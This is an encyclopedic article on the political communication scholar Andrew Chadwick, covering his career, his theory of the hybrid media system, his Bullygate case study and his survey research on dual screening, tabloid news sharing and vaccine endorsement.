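# Andrew Chadwick: career, books and research in political communication

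## Who is Andrew Chadwick, and where has Chadwick worked?

Andrew Chadwick (born 1970) is a British scholar of political communication, the study of how politicians, media and citizens produce, exchange and use information about politics. He is a professor at Loughborough University in the English Midlands. Other researchers know him best for the "hybrid media system", his term for one in which older media (press, broadcasting) and newer media (internet, social media) interact, and power goes to those who can steer information across both. Since 2016, according to his website, he has worked mostly on misinformation, disinformation and other online harms. Misinformation is any false or misleading information, and disinformation is the kind that someone spreads with intent to deceive.

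### Middlesbrough, Birmingham and the LSE

Chadwick comes from Middlesbrough, an industrial town in the north-east of England. His father was a plumber, and his mother worked in a clothes factory until she left to look after her two sons. In Times Higher Education's *Interview with Andrew Chadwick* (2017), he connects this upbringing to his research. His father constantly described how things worked, and Chadwick later saw in this what the sociologist C. Wright Mills called the "sociological imagination", an interest in the mechanisms underneath everyday norms and institutions.

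Until he was 17, Chadwick had not really thought about university. He expected to find a job in the town, perhaps as a local government clerk, and he credits teachers at his sixth-form college with broadening his outlook. In 1989 he became the first in his family to go to university when he started at Birmingham, where he was shocked by how few other working-class students there were. Asked in 2017 what he would do as universities minister for a day, he said he would abolish undergraduate tuition fees and loans and bring back proper maintenance grants, because he believed the current system leads talented working-class teenagers to think university is not for them.

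Chadwick took a first-class degree in political science at Birmingham. He also took courses each year in the university's department of cultural studies, the successor to the Centre for Contemporary Cultural Studies, where the theorist Stuart Hall had worked in the 1970s. Chadwick traces his interest in media to those courses. He then completed a master's degree in government, with distinction, and a PhD at the London School of Economics (LSE). The Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), Britain's public funder of social science, paid for both degrees.

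Chadwick's PhD supervisor was Rodney Barker, a professor at the LSE who died in the summer of 2025. In *Good mentoring can break down class barriers* (October 2025), Chadwick writes that he would not have finished his thesis, or had the confidence to get a lecturing job and start publishing, without Barker's gentle way of introducing a working-class student to academic talk and culture. He remembers Barker as "not a director but an enabler", who drew on history, sociology, anthropology and literary theory, and who let students go their own way without leaving them alone.

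In the tribute, Chadwick also argues that supervisors like Barker played a hidden part in the expansion of British universities between the 1960s and the 1990s by making newcomers feel that they belonged. He fears that universities now have less room for such supervisors, and blames the pursuit of research-assessment metrics and completion rates, centrally directed doctoral training centres, and big teams on massive grants. He draws on his own experience and gives no data on mentoring, so the tribute is better evidence of his own experience and views than of how universities have changed.

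### From Labour history to the internet

Chadwick's thesis, which was unrelated to digital media, became his first book, *Augmenting Democracy*, published by Ashgate in December 1999 and reissued by Routledge in 2018. The book examines the constitutional changes that British radicals, socialists and suffrage feminists wanted in the first quarter of the twentieth century. It follows the campaigns to reform the House of Lords, win the vote for women and introduce proportional representation. Chadwick argues that these movements shared a language of "radical constitutionalism", which allowed them to form alliances.

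Chadwick argues that a shared, older cause, democratic reform of the constitution, helped unite Liberals and Labour in the years before the First World War. Historians had explained this "progressive alliance" by liberals' growing interest in social and economic questions and their move towards the socialists' belief in an active state, an account Chadwick found convincing but incomplete. When the House of Lords rejected the Liberal government's "People's Budget" in 1909, radicals, labourists and socialists were already describing their oppressor in remarkably similar terms. Chadwick reads the crisis as the work of an "anti-Lords alliance" held together by that description. But in his chapter on the campaign for proportional representation, he calls the alliance there fragile and partial.

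The political theorist Bernard Crick called Chadwick's book "a most promising first book" and found its case for radical constitutionalism convincing. Terry Irving, a historian at the University of Sydney, wrote that historians would now find it hard to look for Labour's ideology only in Labour's own publications. Jon Lawrence, then at Liverpool, was less enthusiastic and called the book a useful addition. Chadwick chose these extracts for his own website, so they are unlikely to include any objections the reviewers raised.

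By the time the book came out, Chadwick's interest was shifting to the internet. He told Times Higher Education that he was "suddenly gripped" by its rapid spread in the late 1990s, including the dotcom boom and bust, the growth of online culture and the first experiments in online democratic engagement. His bibliography, *Recent and Forthcoming*, lists nothing on the internet before 2001 and no Labour history after 2000.

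Chadwick's method changed less than his subject. His thesis had treated political ideas as something people do in public, with words, and in a 2000 article in *Political Studies* he developed this into a general approach to studying ideas. In his first article on the internet, a year later, he examined the "electronic face" of government, using concepts from Murray Edelman, an American political scientist who wrote about symbols and language in politics. He was still asking how political actors present themselves to a public. He also drew on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other, because, as he recalls, the mainstream social sciences were slow to adapt.

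For a few years Chadwick pursued both interests. In 2003 he and the political scientist Richard Heffernan edited *The New Labour Reader*, a book on the Labour Party under Tony Blair, and added an online chapter about Britain and the Iraq War. The same year he and Christopher May published an article in the journal *Governance* on "e-government" in the United States, Britain and the European Union, examining how states and citizens would deal with each other online. The journal's editors selected it as a "classic article" in 2022.

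Chadwick was by then in his second known lecturing post. Heffernan had also co-edited a centenary history of the Labour Party, published in 2000, that included a chapter by Chadwick on the party's rise. Palgrave lists Chadwick among the book's contributors as Lecturer in Politics at the University of the West of England.

### Royal Holloway, 2001 to 2017

In 2001 Chadwick joined the interdisciplinary Department of Social and Political Science at Royal Holloway, University of London, as a lecturer, and he stayed at the college for sixteen years. He was also a visiting research fellow at the University of Oxford's Internet Institute from October 2003 to April 2004, according to the institute's *Professor Andrew Chadwick*. He held another visiting fellowship at the American Political Science Association's centre in Washington.

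In 2006, the year he published *Internet Politics*, Chadwick became head of Royal Holloway's new Department of Politics and International Relations. He held the job until 2009 and says the department more than doubled in size during that time. The college made him Professor of Political Science in 2008.

In 2007 Chadwick founded the New Political Communication Unit, a research centre. Most of its founding aims were typical of such a centre: to win grants, organise conferences, publish working papers, run a master's programme and supervise PhD students. The "new" in its name covered the technology it studied, the political behaviour and institutions that were changing along with that technology, and the problems of theory and method that researchers met when they tried to keep up.

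Royal Holloway's *New Political Communication Unit* divides the work into three strands:

- **Political communication:** how the internet affects campaigning, mobilisation and identity, how media bear on war and security, and how audiences and news are changing.
- **Governance:** online democracy, and how representative institutions and public bureaucracies deal with citizens.
- **Policy:** internet regulation, privacy and surveillance, the political economy of newer media, and the digital divide.

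The political communication strand also covers how older and newer "media logics" interact. A media logic is the set of norms, technologies and routines by which a kind of medium selects and presents material. The idea is central to Chadwick's 2013 book *The Hybrid Media System*.

According to his website, Chadwick founded the unit and directed it from 2007 to 2017, but he shared the role for at least part of that time. A June 2015 biography, FFMS's *Andrew Chadwick* (2015), describes him as co-director. The other director was Ben O'Loughlin, a Royal Holloway colleague. They also wrote together, including a long 2013 working paper with two other researchers on how to combine software that mines social media text with human interpretation.

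Several of the PhD students Chadwick supervised in these years went on to work in or near the field. Loughborough University lists Nick Anstead among them. He compared the internet's impact on party politics in Britain and the United States and now teaches at the LSE. James Dennis wrote about "slacktivism", the charge that online activism is a lazy substitute for real activism, and won a dissertation prize from a section of the American Political Science Association. Aaron Bastani, whose 2015 thesis was on protest in austerity Britain, co-founded the left-wing outlet Novara Media.

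Outside the college, Chadwick served unpaid in 2013–14 as one of the eight original members of the Commission on Civil Society and Democratic Engagement. Its founders set it up because they were concerned about a government bill on lobbying and on campaigning by groups other than political parties.

The unit continued after Chadwick left, with O'Loughlin as sole director. Its core team now includes six other academics and has links to colleagues in media arts, management, psychology and computer science.

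### Loughborough and the Online Civic Culture Centre

In August 2017, Chadwick and his closest research partner, Cristian Vaccari, left Royal Holloway for new positions in political communication at Loughborough. Chadwick was the first professor Loughborough appointed through Excellence 100, a campaign it had begun earlier that year to recruit up to 100 outstanding academics across many disciplines.

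Within six months, in February 2018, he had founded the Online Civic Culture Centre (O3C) with £300,000 from the university's Adventure Research Programme. Its original name included "Centre for Doctoral Training", and PhD students were a large part of it from the start. Loughborough University's *Centre for Information Management* lists ten academic supervisors and five PhD researchers in the early team. They came from communication, information science, social psychology and sociology.

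The centre's main question was whether the features of social media that let citizens express themselves, exchange opinions and organise quickly also help to spread falsehood, intolerance and hatred. Loughborough University's *Online Civic Culture Centre (O3C)* describes a second task, to identify and promote the benefits of social media for civic life. This second task is hard to find in the centre's later research. The topics listed in Loughborough University's *About Us*, written after the centre ended, are almost all harms: deception, conspiracy thinking and vaccine hesitancy, misogynist extremism, deepfakes (video, audio or images made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not), and false information in election campaigns.

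The doctoral projects covered a range of topics. Catherine Baker analysed the Incel Wiki, an online encyclopedia by and for misogynist "incels", and showed how its writers use pseudo-science to shield their beliefs from criticism. Dayei Oh compared emotion and incivility in arguments about abortion on social media in Britain, Ireland and South Korea. Rachel Armitage studied the skills that help people recognise and challenge false information, and now works on online safety at Ofcom, the British communications regulator. Harvey Dodds, who finished in 2025, studied how social media representations relate to perceptions of social class. In January 2022, another student, Meghan Conroy, suspended a PhD on far-right influencers to advise the US congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol.

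More funding came over time. The ESRC funded one PhD student, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded a postdoctoral researcher. The polling company Opinium supplied data, some of it free. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £347,000 for the Everyday Misinformation Project, a study of personal messaging (private one-to-one and group messaging on services such as WhatsApp). This grant was larger than the university's original award. The project ran until 2024, according to Loughborough University's *Research Projects*. O3C published five public reports between 2019 and 2024, and two of the last three came directly from the project's work on WhatsApp's warning labels.

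Loughborough University's *The Online Civic Culture Centre (O3C)* gives the centre's dates as February 2018 to February 2025, although Chadwick's own biography and his Oxford profile still call him its director. The university's account gives no reason for the closure. The centre may have finished its funded work, since the Leverhulme project had ended the year before and most of the PhD students had graduated, but this is an inference from the dates.

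Chadwick remains at Loughborough as Professor of Political Communication. In 2026 Loughborough University's *Professor Andrew Chadwick* also lists him as the university's lead for communication and media in the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the British state's assessment of university research. In his tribute to Barker, he blamed REF metrics, doctoral training centres and big grants for squeezing out a gentler kind of supervision, though he has helped run all three. He also teaches undergraduate courses on digital media and society and on influencer culture, and a master's course on political communication in the digital age.

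### Fellowships and the Oxford book series

The Academy of Social Sciences made Chadwick a fellow in 2022, one of 40 people it chose that autumn. The academy selects fellows after peer review, for contributions to policy and practice as well as scholarship, according to Loughborough University's *Loughborough Professor made Fellow of the Academy of Social Sciences*. Chadwick is also a fellow of the Royal Society of Arts.

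Chadwick has influenced the field partly through Oxford Studies in Digital Politics, an Oxford University Press book series that he founded and still edits. The series began in 2010. As of June 2026, Chadwick's *Book Series* lists 51 published titles and five forthcoming ones. Two of the 51 are second editions, so the series has 49 separate published works. They range from Philip Howard's 2010 study of information technology and political Islam to Annelise Russell's 2026 book on how the US Congress communicates.

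Books in the series have won 25 awards. Mohamed Zayani's book on online dissent in Tunisia won five. Another nine were best-book awards from the American Political Science Association's section on information technology and politics, which books in the series won every year from 2020 to 2023. This is a strong record within one specialist community, and it suggests that much of that community's work is now published in a single series.

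Chadwick works with authors early in a project and then takes the proposal through peer review. The press's boards then decide whether to accept it. He has disclosed that he receives a small fee for each contract and a small royalty on each sale, and that neither is tied to a quota of new titles. The series includes both editions of his best-known book, *The Hybrid Media System*.

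## What do Chadwick's main books argue?

*Internet Politics* (2006), Chadwick's first book on the internet, is a 400-page survey of how new communication technologies were affecting politics. It covers parties and elections, pressure groups, social movements, public bureaucracies and global governance, according to the summary in Bookbot's *Andrew Chadwick Libri*. In 2007 it won the best book award of the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies.

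Chadwick wrote in these years about both e-government and e-democracy, which uses the internet to give citizens more say. In 2003 he urged researchers to bring e-democracy "back in" to the study of online government, and asked in a shorter piece whether the government was disregarding it. In 2011 he looked inside the institution that ran one online scheme for engaging citizens for the causes of its failure.

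Chadwick and Philip Howard edited *The Handbook of Internet Politics* (2009), a collection that Chadwick describes as the first handbook to deal with the field's most significant debates. The editors co-wrote its introduction and conclusion, and Chadwick and Nick Anstead contributed a chapter on how to compare parties' online campaigning across countries.

### From hybrid organisations to hybrid news

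Chadwick's best-known idea, hybridity, began with a 2007 article about political organisations in the journal *Political Communication*. He asked whether the internet was making parties and interest groups more like social movements, which are looser networks. He found that they were selectively borrowing online "repertoires", or ways of organising and campaigning, from these movements. He called the resulting mixture "organizational hybridity".

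He also identified a new kind of group, the "hybrid mobilisation movement". In a later article on the British campaign group 38 Degrees, Chadwick and Dennis recall that MoveOn, which began in the United States in 1998, was the only example in the mid-2000s. They treat hybrid organisations and hybrid media as separate but related ideas.

Two events in Britain in 2010 shifted Chadwick's attention from organisations to news. One was the first live televised debate between party leaders, on 15 April. In *Britain's First Live Televised Party Leaders' Debate* (2011), Chadwick calls the debate arguably the most important development in the media's treatment of politics since television arrived in the 1959 campaign. He studied how broadcasters, newspapers and online media interacted before, during and after it. The other was "Bullygate", a scandal in February about the prime minister, Gordon Brown.

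Chadwick used these cases to develop the "political information cycle", which he proposed as a replacement for the "news cycle". Earlier researchers had mostly described political news as a contest among a small elite of politicians, officials, press officers and journalists. Chadwick argued that people outside this elite could now intervene at several points in a story's life. The timing had also become more complicated, because material could sit in online archives for weeks and then return to the news.

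He calls the people and outlets involved in such a story an "assemblage", a loose, temporary group whose members depend on each other and can join or leave as events develop.

### How the Bullygate story moved

In *The Political Information Cycle in a Hybrid News System* (2011), Chadwick reconstructs, often to the minute, how a news story about Prime Minister Gordon Brown developed a few weeks before a general election. The *Observer* newspaper was about to print extracts from a book by the political journalist Andrew Rawnsley, who alleged that Brown had mistreated staff in Downing Street, which Brown denied.

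The *Mail on Sunday* had put some of the claims on its front page three weeks earlier, with little effect. On Saturday 20 February, Brown told Channel 4 News that he had never hit anyone. The programme put the interview online at 4 p.m., three hours before broadcasting it, and within 20 minutes three newspapers had the denial on their websites. At 9.33 p.m. one of the programme's editors, who had seen the *Observer* extracts early, tweeted an allegation that the head of the civil service had reprimanded Brown. Downing Street denied it within the hour, before the *Observer* had published anything.

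On Sunday morning Lord Mandelson, a senior minister, defended the government on BBC television, calling the affair a publicity stunt for the book and the newspaper. Five papers soon reported his remarks. By the afternoon it was Rawnsley's word against the government's, and the story seemed to have stalled.

Then, at 4.52 p.m., an ITV journalist tweeted that a charity, the National Bullying Helpline, had received calls from Downing Street staff. Rawnsley retweeted her 56 seconds later. The story now seemed to have an independent witness. The BBC put a video interview with the charity's head online at 5.48 p.m. to get ahead of ITV's 6 p.m. bulletin. That evening, most of the national press added the claim to their websites without raising doubts about the charity.

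Twitter users had already started to. At 5.27 p.m. a copywriter in Yorkshire pointed out that one of the helpline's patrons was a Conservative MP. A mature student on Teesside retweeted her. Nine minutes later the Channel 4 presenter Krishnan Guru-Murthy, who followed the student, told his 20,000 followers about the charity's Conservative links. Channel 4 News led on Bullygate that evening but left the helpline out, although its staff knew about the claim.

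At 9.16 p.m. an IT engineer who supported Labour sent Guru-Murthy a link to an obscure blog criticising the helpline. Just before 11.30 the blogger Adam Bienkov collected the doubts in a single post. He had also found in public records that the charity was late filing its accounts and had registered only £852 of spending since it was set up.

On Monday broadcasters began reporting the doubts about the helpline. A presenter on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme read out emails from its unhappy clients, and one of the helpline's patrons resigned. The Conservative leader, David Cameron, briefly revived the story by calling for an official inquiry. By the evening the remaining patrons had resigned, and Chadwick considers the story effectively finished by the BBC's ten o'clock news. Three days later the Charity Commission announced a formal investigation of 160 complaints about the helpline.

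Chadwick argues that a few outsiders could change what the news was about, even though professional journalists and politicians remained dominant. A small number of people made the decisive interventions, and most of the outsiders were politically motivated.

Chadwick logged websites, tweets and broadcasts as they appeared, so the order of events is well documented. But he acknowledges that he can only infer that exchanges on Twitter helped persuade Channel 4 to leave the helpline out. Guru-Murthy may have found the Conservative links himself, since he had tweeted that he was looking into the charity and mentioned a quotation on its website.

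### *The Hybrid Media System*

By August 2011 Chadwick (2011) had combined this work on news with a study of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, in a conference paper that anticipated his next book, *The Hybrid Media System*, published in 2013. He wrote the book partly out of frustration. In the interview *All political communication is hybrid* (Valeriani, 2014), he recalls that internet scholars had split into an "everything changes" camp and a "nothing changes" camp, and that by the end of the 2000s he was uncomfortable with studying digital media on their own.

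The book's central claim is that people gain power when they create, tap or steer flows of information across media in ways that suit their goals and increase or limit what others can do. Chadwick sees power as part of relationships, so it varies with the setting. A blogger usually has little power over a prime minister but may have some for an evening if a broadcaster needs what the blogger knows. Chadwick took this view of power partly from Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, international relations scholars who studied how states of unequal strength depend on each other.

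Chadwick adapted the idea of media logics from the sociologists David Altheide and Robert Snow, who introduced "media logic" in 1979 to describe how the norms of mass media had spread into other areas of life. They wrote about a single logic in an age of mass broadcasting. *Politics in the Age of Hybrid Media* (Chadwick, Dennis and Smith, 2016) explains that Chadwick's book deals with several logics that compete and combine. Politicians, journalists and activists must constantly judge which medium or mixture of media best suits their aims.

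Timing is another source of power. Some people gain it by acting before anyone else is ready, others by delaying or by reviving archived material. The editor who tweeted the *Observer*'s allegation on a Saturday night, hours before the paper came out, had more influence at that moment than the newspaper itself.

Chadwick's main American case is Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. He argues that Obama's real innovation was to combine online organising, television and local volunteers, though many people remembered the campaign as a victory for the internet. The campaign raised $500 million of its $750 million online. Of the $407 million it spent on advertising, only $17 million, about 4%, went to online advertisements.

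He makes a similar case about Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president. Commentators often blamed Tina Fey's impressions of her on *Saturday Night Live*, which spread widely online, for damaging her reputation. Chadwick gives equal weight to investigative reporting by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, which he says gave the comedians licence to mock her. This is plausible, but the sequence of coverage alone cannot show how much of the damage came from the reporting and how much from the comedy.

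In the chapter on WikiLeaks, Chadwick argues that the organisation and professional newspapers such as the *Guardian* depended on each other. Together they built a way of working with leaked documents, which he told Valeriani later made possible the *Guardian*'s handling of Edward Snowden's leaks from the US National Security Agency. The case also illustrates his view that people who help to build a system are better placed to use it afterwards.

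The remaining chapters cover journalists, activists, parties and government. Chadwick used interviews, documents and what he calls "live ethnography", which means following events across media as they happen and then telling the story of who did what. He said in the interview that he has nothing against large-scale data analysis, but he thinks a researcher needs to know a political system well before interpreting data about it. He expected that scholars who compare countries statistically would "probably not like" the book.

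Other researchers have since applied the approach elsewhere, with mixed results. Chadwick and colleagues describe a study by Andreas Jungherr of Germany's 2009 election, in which the most popular retweets about the televised debates partly followed the broadcasts and partly departed from them. In Norway, however, Eli Skogerbø and Arne Krumsvik found that journalists rarely used candidates' social media posts as material for campaign stories. Parties did better by arranging local events for newspapers to cover. Older media still had most of the influence there, and the exchange that Chadwick saw during Bullygate was much weaker.

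The book won the 2014 best book award of the American Political Science Association's section on information technology and politics. In 2015 it was a semi-finalist for the Media Ecology Association's Marshall McLuhan award, and in 2016 it won the *International Journal of Press/Politics* award for an outstanding book from the previous ten years. Chadwick lists these honours on a page of his website titled *The Hybrid Media System*, along with a Chinese translation and extracts from favourable reviews.

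In one of those extracts, Philip Napoli of Rutgers University called the close detail of the case studies essential, because a single tweet could now set off a chain reaction across the media. In another, Jonathan Sullivan of the University of Nottingham wrote that newcomers such as bloggers found openings early on, but that traditional holders of power later regrouped and reasserted themselves.

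The second edition of *The Hybrid Media System* (Chadwick, 2017) added a preface and an "extensive new chapter" on the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's campaign suited the theory well because it combined tweets, which gave journalists a constant supply of stories, with the much older techniques of rallies, press conferences and interviews. The chapter's title refers to the "intensification" of the hybrid media system, so Chadwick saw Trump as pushing existing trends further. In a lecture in Rome in December 2017, Chadwick described Trump as using both social and mainstream media to turn "celebrity capital" into political capital.

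### Is everything hybrid?

Witschge, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with the mess (we made)*, call Chadwick's book the most important one for understanding the hybrid media system. But they criticise a wider "hybrid turn" in journalism research, to which they say they contributed. They argue that "hybrid" has become a catch-all for anything complicated, and that researchers who use it this way name the complexity without explaining it.

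They also argue that calling today's media hybrid implies a purer past that never existed. Pamphlets were already part of everyday politics in seventeenth-century England, and news in pre-revolutionary France travelled through gossip, songs and books as well as official journals. In their view, the term "hybrid" also still depends on the old opposites, since a researcher who says that a blogger is both amateur and professional is relying on the distinction between the two.

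Daniel Hallin, Mellado and Mancini make related criticisms in *The Concept of Hybridity in Journalism Studies* (2021). They warn against "presentism" and against contrasting hybrid forms with "pure" ones, and they take seriously the possibility that hybridity is universal. They propose a "hybridity cycle" for thinking about stability and change. Chadwick had praised Hallin and Mancini's earlier book, *Comparing Media Systems*, in 2014 for its historical detail.

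Chadwick had already answered the historical objection in 2013, in a chapter called "All Media Systems Have Been Hybrid". But that answer makes the catch-all objection harder to meet, because if every media system has been hybrid, the word cannot identify what is new about this one. His best defence is in the interview with Valeriani, where he calls hybrid thinking "essentially a scholarly disposition", a habit of asking "not only, but also" instead of "either/or". On that view, the label only helps researchers decide where to look, and the case studies have to supply the explanation, so the defence does not cover a study that merely calls its subject hybrid. The Bullygate case study explains its subject well, because Chadwick can show who altered the story and when.

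In the same interview, Chadwick challenged scholars who explain media power mainly through capitalism and corporate control. He doubted that Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky's "manufacturing consent", a theory of how news media serve powerful interests, could easily be applied to the digital era. He thought newer work on social media as a form of exploitation was also in danger of "answering all the questions in advance". He agreed that big media, political elites and large companies are often in control, but he wanted researchers to establish that case by case.

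Witschge and colleagues also objected that talk of hybridity can become a way to avoid questions about what journalism ought to be. Thomas Schillemans of Utrecht University, by contrast, praised Chadwick for avoiding simple verdicts about "threats" to democracy or "chances" for it. After 2016 Chadwick became much more willing to give such verdicts.

### From engagement to harm

Chadwick's talks and articles roughly track the change. In 2012 he wrote in the *Independent* that digital petitions were replacing parties as the engine of popular democracy. He called a 2015 lecture "The Digital Republic Didn't Happen, But the News Isn't All Bad", and by 2018 he was speaking on "Social Media Platforms: A Crisis of Democracy?" He still had some hope for participation. In 2017 he told Times Higher Education that campaign elites were using data science to organise voters from above, while Labour supporters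 under Jeremy Corbyn were remaking their party from below.

He set out his reasons for the change in an 8,000-word essay, *The New Crisis of Public Communication* (2019), which drew on two years of talks and on the ideas behind the Online Civic Culture Centre. Loughborough University's *New O3C Article by Andrew Chadwick* summarises its four criticisms of research on digital media and politics:

- **Choice of cases:** researchers had mostly studied movements that were progressive or supported liberal democracy.
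- **The "engagement gaze":** they asked whether parties and news organisations were making enough room for online engagement, whatever the motives and goals of the people engaging.
- **Emotion and reason:** they underestimated how far the feelings that hold a group together can conflict with reasoned debate.
- **The "rationality expectation":** they expected people to behave rationally online, and neglected how much in digital culture stays uncertain.

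Chadwick argues that together these habits hid ways in which digital media may be helping to erode norms of authenticity, rationality, tolerance and trust. He presents digital media as one factor among others. The essay criticizes research methods, so it does not measure how much harm digital media have done.

The criticism also applies to much of his own earlier work, which covered MoveOn, 38 Degrees and the Obama campaign, all broadly progressive. During Bullygate, outsiders used Twitter to expose a doubtful source, but people can intervene in the same way to spread falsehoods. Chadwick's definition of power covers both uses because it concerns who can steer information, whether or not the information is true.

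In the book chapter *Four challenges for the future of digital politics research*, Chadwick (2020) repeated the argument and blamed two decades of work "driven by normatively pro-digital media perspectives". The same year, Adrienne Russell, a professor of communication at the University of Washington, published an interview with him called *Coming to terms with dysfunctional hybridity*. The phrase "dysfunctional hybridity" adds a judgement that Chadwick mostly withheld in his 2013 theory, that a media system can be hybrid and also work badly for democracy.

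In a 2022 article in *Communication Theory*, Chadwick and James Stanyer propose deception as a "bridging concept" between disinformation, misinformation and misperceptions (the false beliefs people hold). Focusing on deception draws attention to how a deceiver's intentions relate to what an audience comes to believe. According to Chadwick, the article received an honourable mention for the International Communication Association's Kaid-Sanders Award.

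He has since returned to the older subject. In May 2026 he gave a lecture in Luxembourg called "What is Gone and What Remains in the Research on Digital Engagement?", also the title of his chapter for a Routledge collection.

Chadwick's next book has the working title *Social Media and the Future of Democracy*, which he also used for two keynote lectures in the autumn of 2018. In September 2026, he still listed the book in *Books* as forthcoming from Oxford University Press, without a date.

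## What did Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari find together?

Cristian Vaccari studies how parties, campaigns and citizens interact on digital media, often by comparing countries. He earned his first degree at the University of Bologna and his PhD in Milan. While he was a Reader at Royal Holloway, he held a post at Bologna and led a three-year comparative project on social media and politics. Italy's education ministry gave the project more than €900,000, according to SMaPP Global's *Cristian Vaccari Bio*.

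Vaccari moved to Loughborough with Chadwick in 2017, later became a professor there, and directed the university's Centre for Research in Communication and Culture. In September 2023 he left for Edinburgh, where he holds the Chair in Future Governance, Public Policy, and Technology, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Cristian Vaccari*. In *After social media* (2026), his inaugural lecture there, he argued that increasingly automated platforms are shifting responsibility for democratic norms on to citizens. Much of his research with Chadwick is about how citizens handle that responsibility when they comment on news, share it, correct each other or keep quiet.

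Like his books, Chadwick's studies with Vaccari cover older and newer media together, but they rely much less on case studies and much more on surveys and, later, experiments.

### Dual screening and political engagement

In spring 2014 Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, and Nigel Farage, the leader of the UK Independence Party, debated Britain's role in Europe twice, once on radio and once on television. Many people followed them by "dual screening", which means reading or posting about a live broadcast on a second device. Vaccari, Chadwick and O'Loughlin (2015), in *Dual-Screening the Political*, asked whether dual screening draws people further into politics.

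They collected about 453,000 tweets about the debates and invited 22,000 randomly chosen people who had posted them to take a survey. In three days 1,634 people completed it. Seven weeks later, just after the European Parliament election, 761 of them answered a second survey. The researchers asked how likely people were to take part in political activities over the next year, and sorted these activities into talking about politics, supporting a party or candidate, and civic action such as joining a protest.

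In the first survey, 71% had read about the debates on social media as they happened, but only 53% had watched or listened live. About 48% had commented live, and they scored higher on all three kinds of engagement. This association could mean that commenting increased engagement, but people who are already keen on politics are also more likely to comment.

The second survey was a better test because the researchers could account for how engaged each person had been at the start, and most of the associations disappeared when they did. People who had followed a hashtag into a conversation still scored slightly higher on political talk and party activity, and live commenters scored slightly higher on civic action. The differences ranged from 1.2 points on a 30-point scale to 1.7 points on a 40-point one. Just watching or reading made no detectable difference.

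Vaccari and colleagues conclude that active dual screening can increase engagement, but the evidence is fairly thin. They tested nine practices against three kinds of engagement, and three of the 27 associations in the second survey passed the usual 5% threshold, when one or two would be expected by chance. People whose interest was already rising may also have been more likely to join in. The main limit is that everyone in the sample had tweeted about the debates, and three-quarters of those who answered both surveys were "very interested" in politics. The researchers argue that this makes any increase more remarkable, but it leaves open how dual screening affects less political viewers. Homero Gil de Zúñiga and colleagues had found a similar association between "second screening" and online engagement in a more general sample.

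The article won the American Political Science Association's 2016 Walter Lippmann Award for the best article on political communication. In *Why People Dual Screen Political Debates* (2017), Chadwick, O'Loughlin and Vaccari used the same two-survey design to study the main debate of the 2015 general election, with 2,351 people in the first survey and 1,168 in the second.

### Tabloids and false news

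On Remembrance Sunday in 2016, the *Sun* and the *Daily Mail* published photographs that seemed to show the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, dancing on his way to the national war memorial. He was walking and talking with a 92-year-old veteran, whom the papers' picture editors had cropped out. Social media users spread the pictures widely.

In *Do Tabloids Poison the Well of Social Media?* (2018), Chadwick, Vaccari and O'Loughlin argue that research on "fake news" should look at Britain's mainstream tabloids as well as obscure websites. They asked whether people who share more tabloid news are also more likely to share false or exaggerated news, behaviour they call "democratically dysfunctional".

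During the 2017 general election campaign, they sent survey invitations to nearly 40,000 Twitter users who had shared articles from five tabloids or followed the papers' accounts. They analysed answers from 1,313 people. They also collected their tweets from the 47 days before the survey, so they could see which outlets each person had shared instead of relying on that person's memory.

About two-thirds (67.7%) said they had shared an exaggerated or made-up story in the past month. Most had done so unknowingly, but 17.1% had shared a story they knew was exaggerated, and 8.9% had shared one they thought was made up. The more tabloid articles people had tweeted, the more likely they were to report this behaviour. The researchers estimate that an average respondent who shared one tabloid story in the whole period had a 62% chance of reporting it, compared with 72% for someone who shared one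 every day.

This finding is again an association. The researchers did not ask where the false stories came from, so tabloid sharers may have found some of them elsewhere. About four-fifths of the respondents had tweeted a tabloid article, so the 67.7% figure does not describe the British public or even Twitter users in general. Chadwick and Vaccari later surveyed a representative sample of the British public about sharing news.

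Chadwick and colleagues also stress that, of six types of news outlet, only tabloids had a statistically significant link to false sharing, and that "not even" the Russian state broadcaster RT had one. But their estimate for RT was almost as large as the one for tabloids (0.141 against 0.164), though less precise, so the data do not establish that tabloids are worse than RT in this respect.

The researchers found that other users often failed to correct false news. Someone who knowingly shared a made-up story had an estimated 52% chance of being challenged, compared with 23% for someone who had believed the story at the time. People who mostly talked politics with those they agreed with were less likely to be challenged. People who shared news to entertain or upset others, or to start a debate, were more likely to report having shared false news, while those who wanted to inform or persuade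 were less likely to.

The article received an honourable mention for a 2019 award from the International Communication Association's journalism division, according to Chadwick.

### Who would encourage others to get vaccinated?

In 2020 Chadwick and Vaccari joined the Oxford Coronavirus Explanations, Attitudes, and Narratives project (OCEANS), which studied why people hesitated to take a Covid-19 vaccine. Daniel Freeman of Oxford's psychiatry department led the project. Chadwick contributed expertise in "online social endorsement", according to Loughborough University. The term refers to how people recommend something, or warn against it, to others they know online.

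In *Online Social Endorsement and Covid-19 Vaccine Hesitancy in the United Kingdom*, Chadwick, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) studied who intended to use social media or messaging apps to encourage or discourage vaccination. They surveyed 5,114 adults, with quotas to match the British population, in September and October 2020, before any vaccine was approved.

About 33% planned to encourage others to get vaccinated, about 10% planned to discourage them, 40% planned to do neither, and 18% did not know. The 10% includes people who would only urge others to be cautious. About 5% said they would actually discourage vaccination on social media, and about 4% on messaging apps.

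As the researchers expected, people who doubted the vaccine themselves were more likely to plan to discourage others. The researchers also sorted people into six groups by how they got their news about Covid-19:

- **"Super seekers"**, who used every kind of source heavily, leaned furthest towards encouraging vaccination.
- **People who depended on social media** leaned more towards discouraging it the more they believed in secret plots by powerful groups.
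- **People who depended on television** leaned slightly further towards discouragement than people who avoided the news. But among television viewers, personal doubts were less closely tied to plans to discourage others.

These differences between groups were mostly small. When the researchers allowed the effect of personal doubt to vary with people's news habits, their model explained 38.5% of the variation in people's plans, up from 37.6%.

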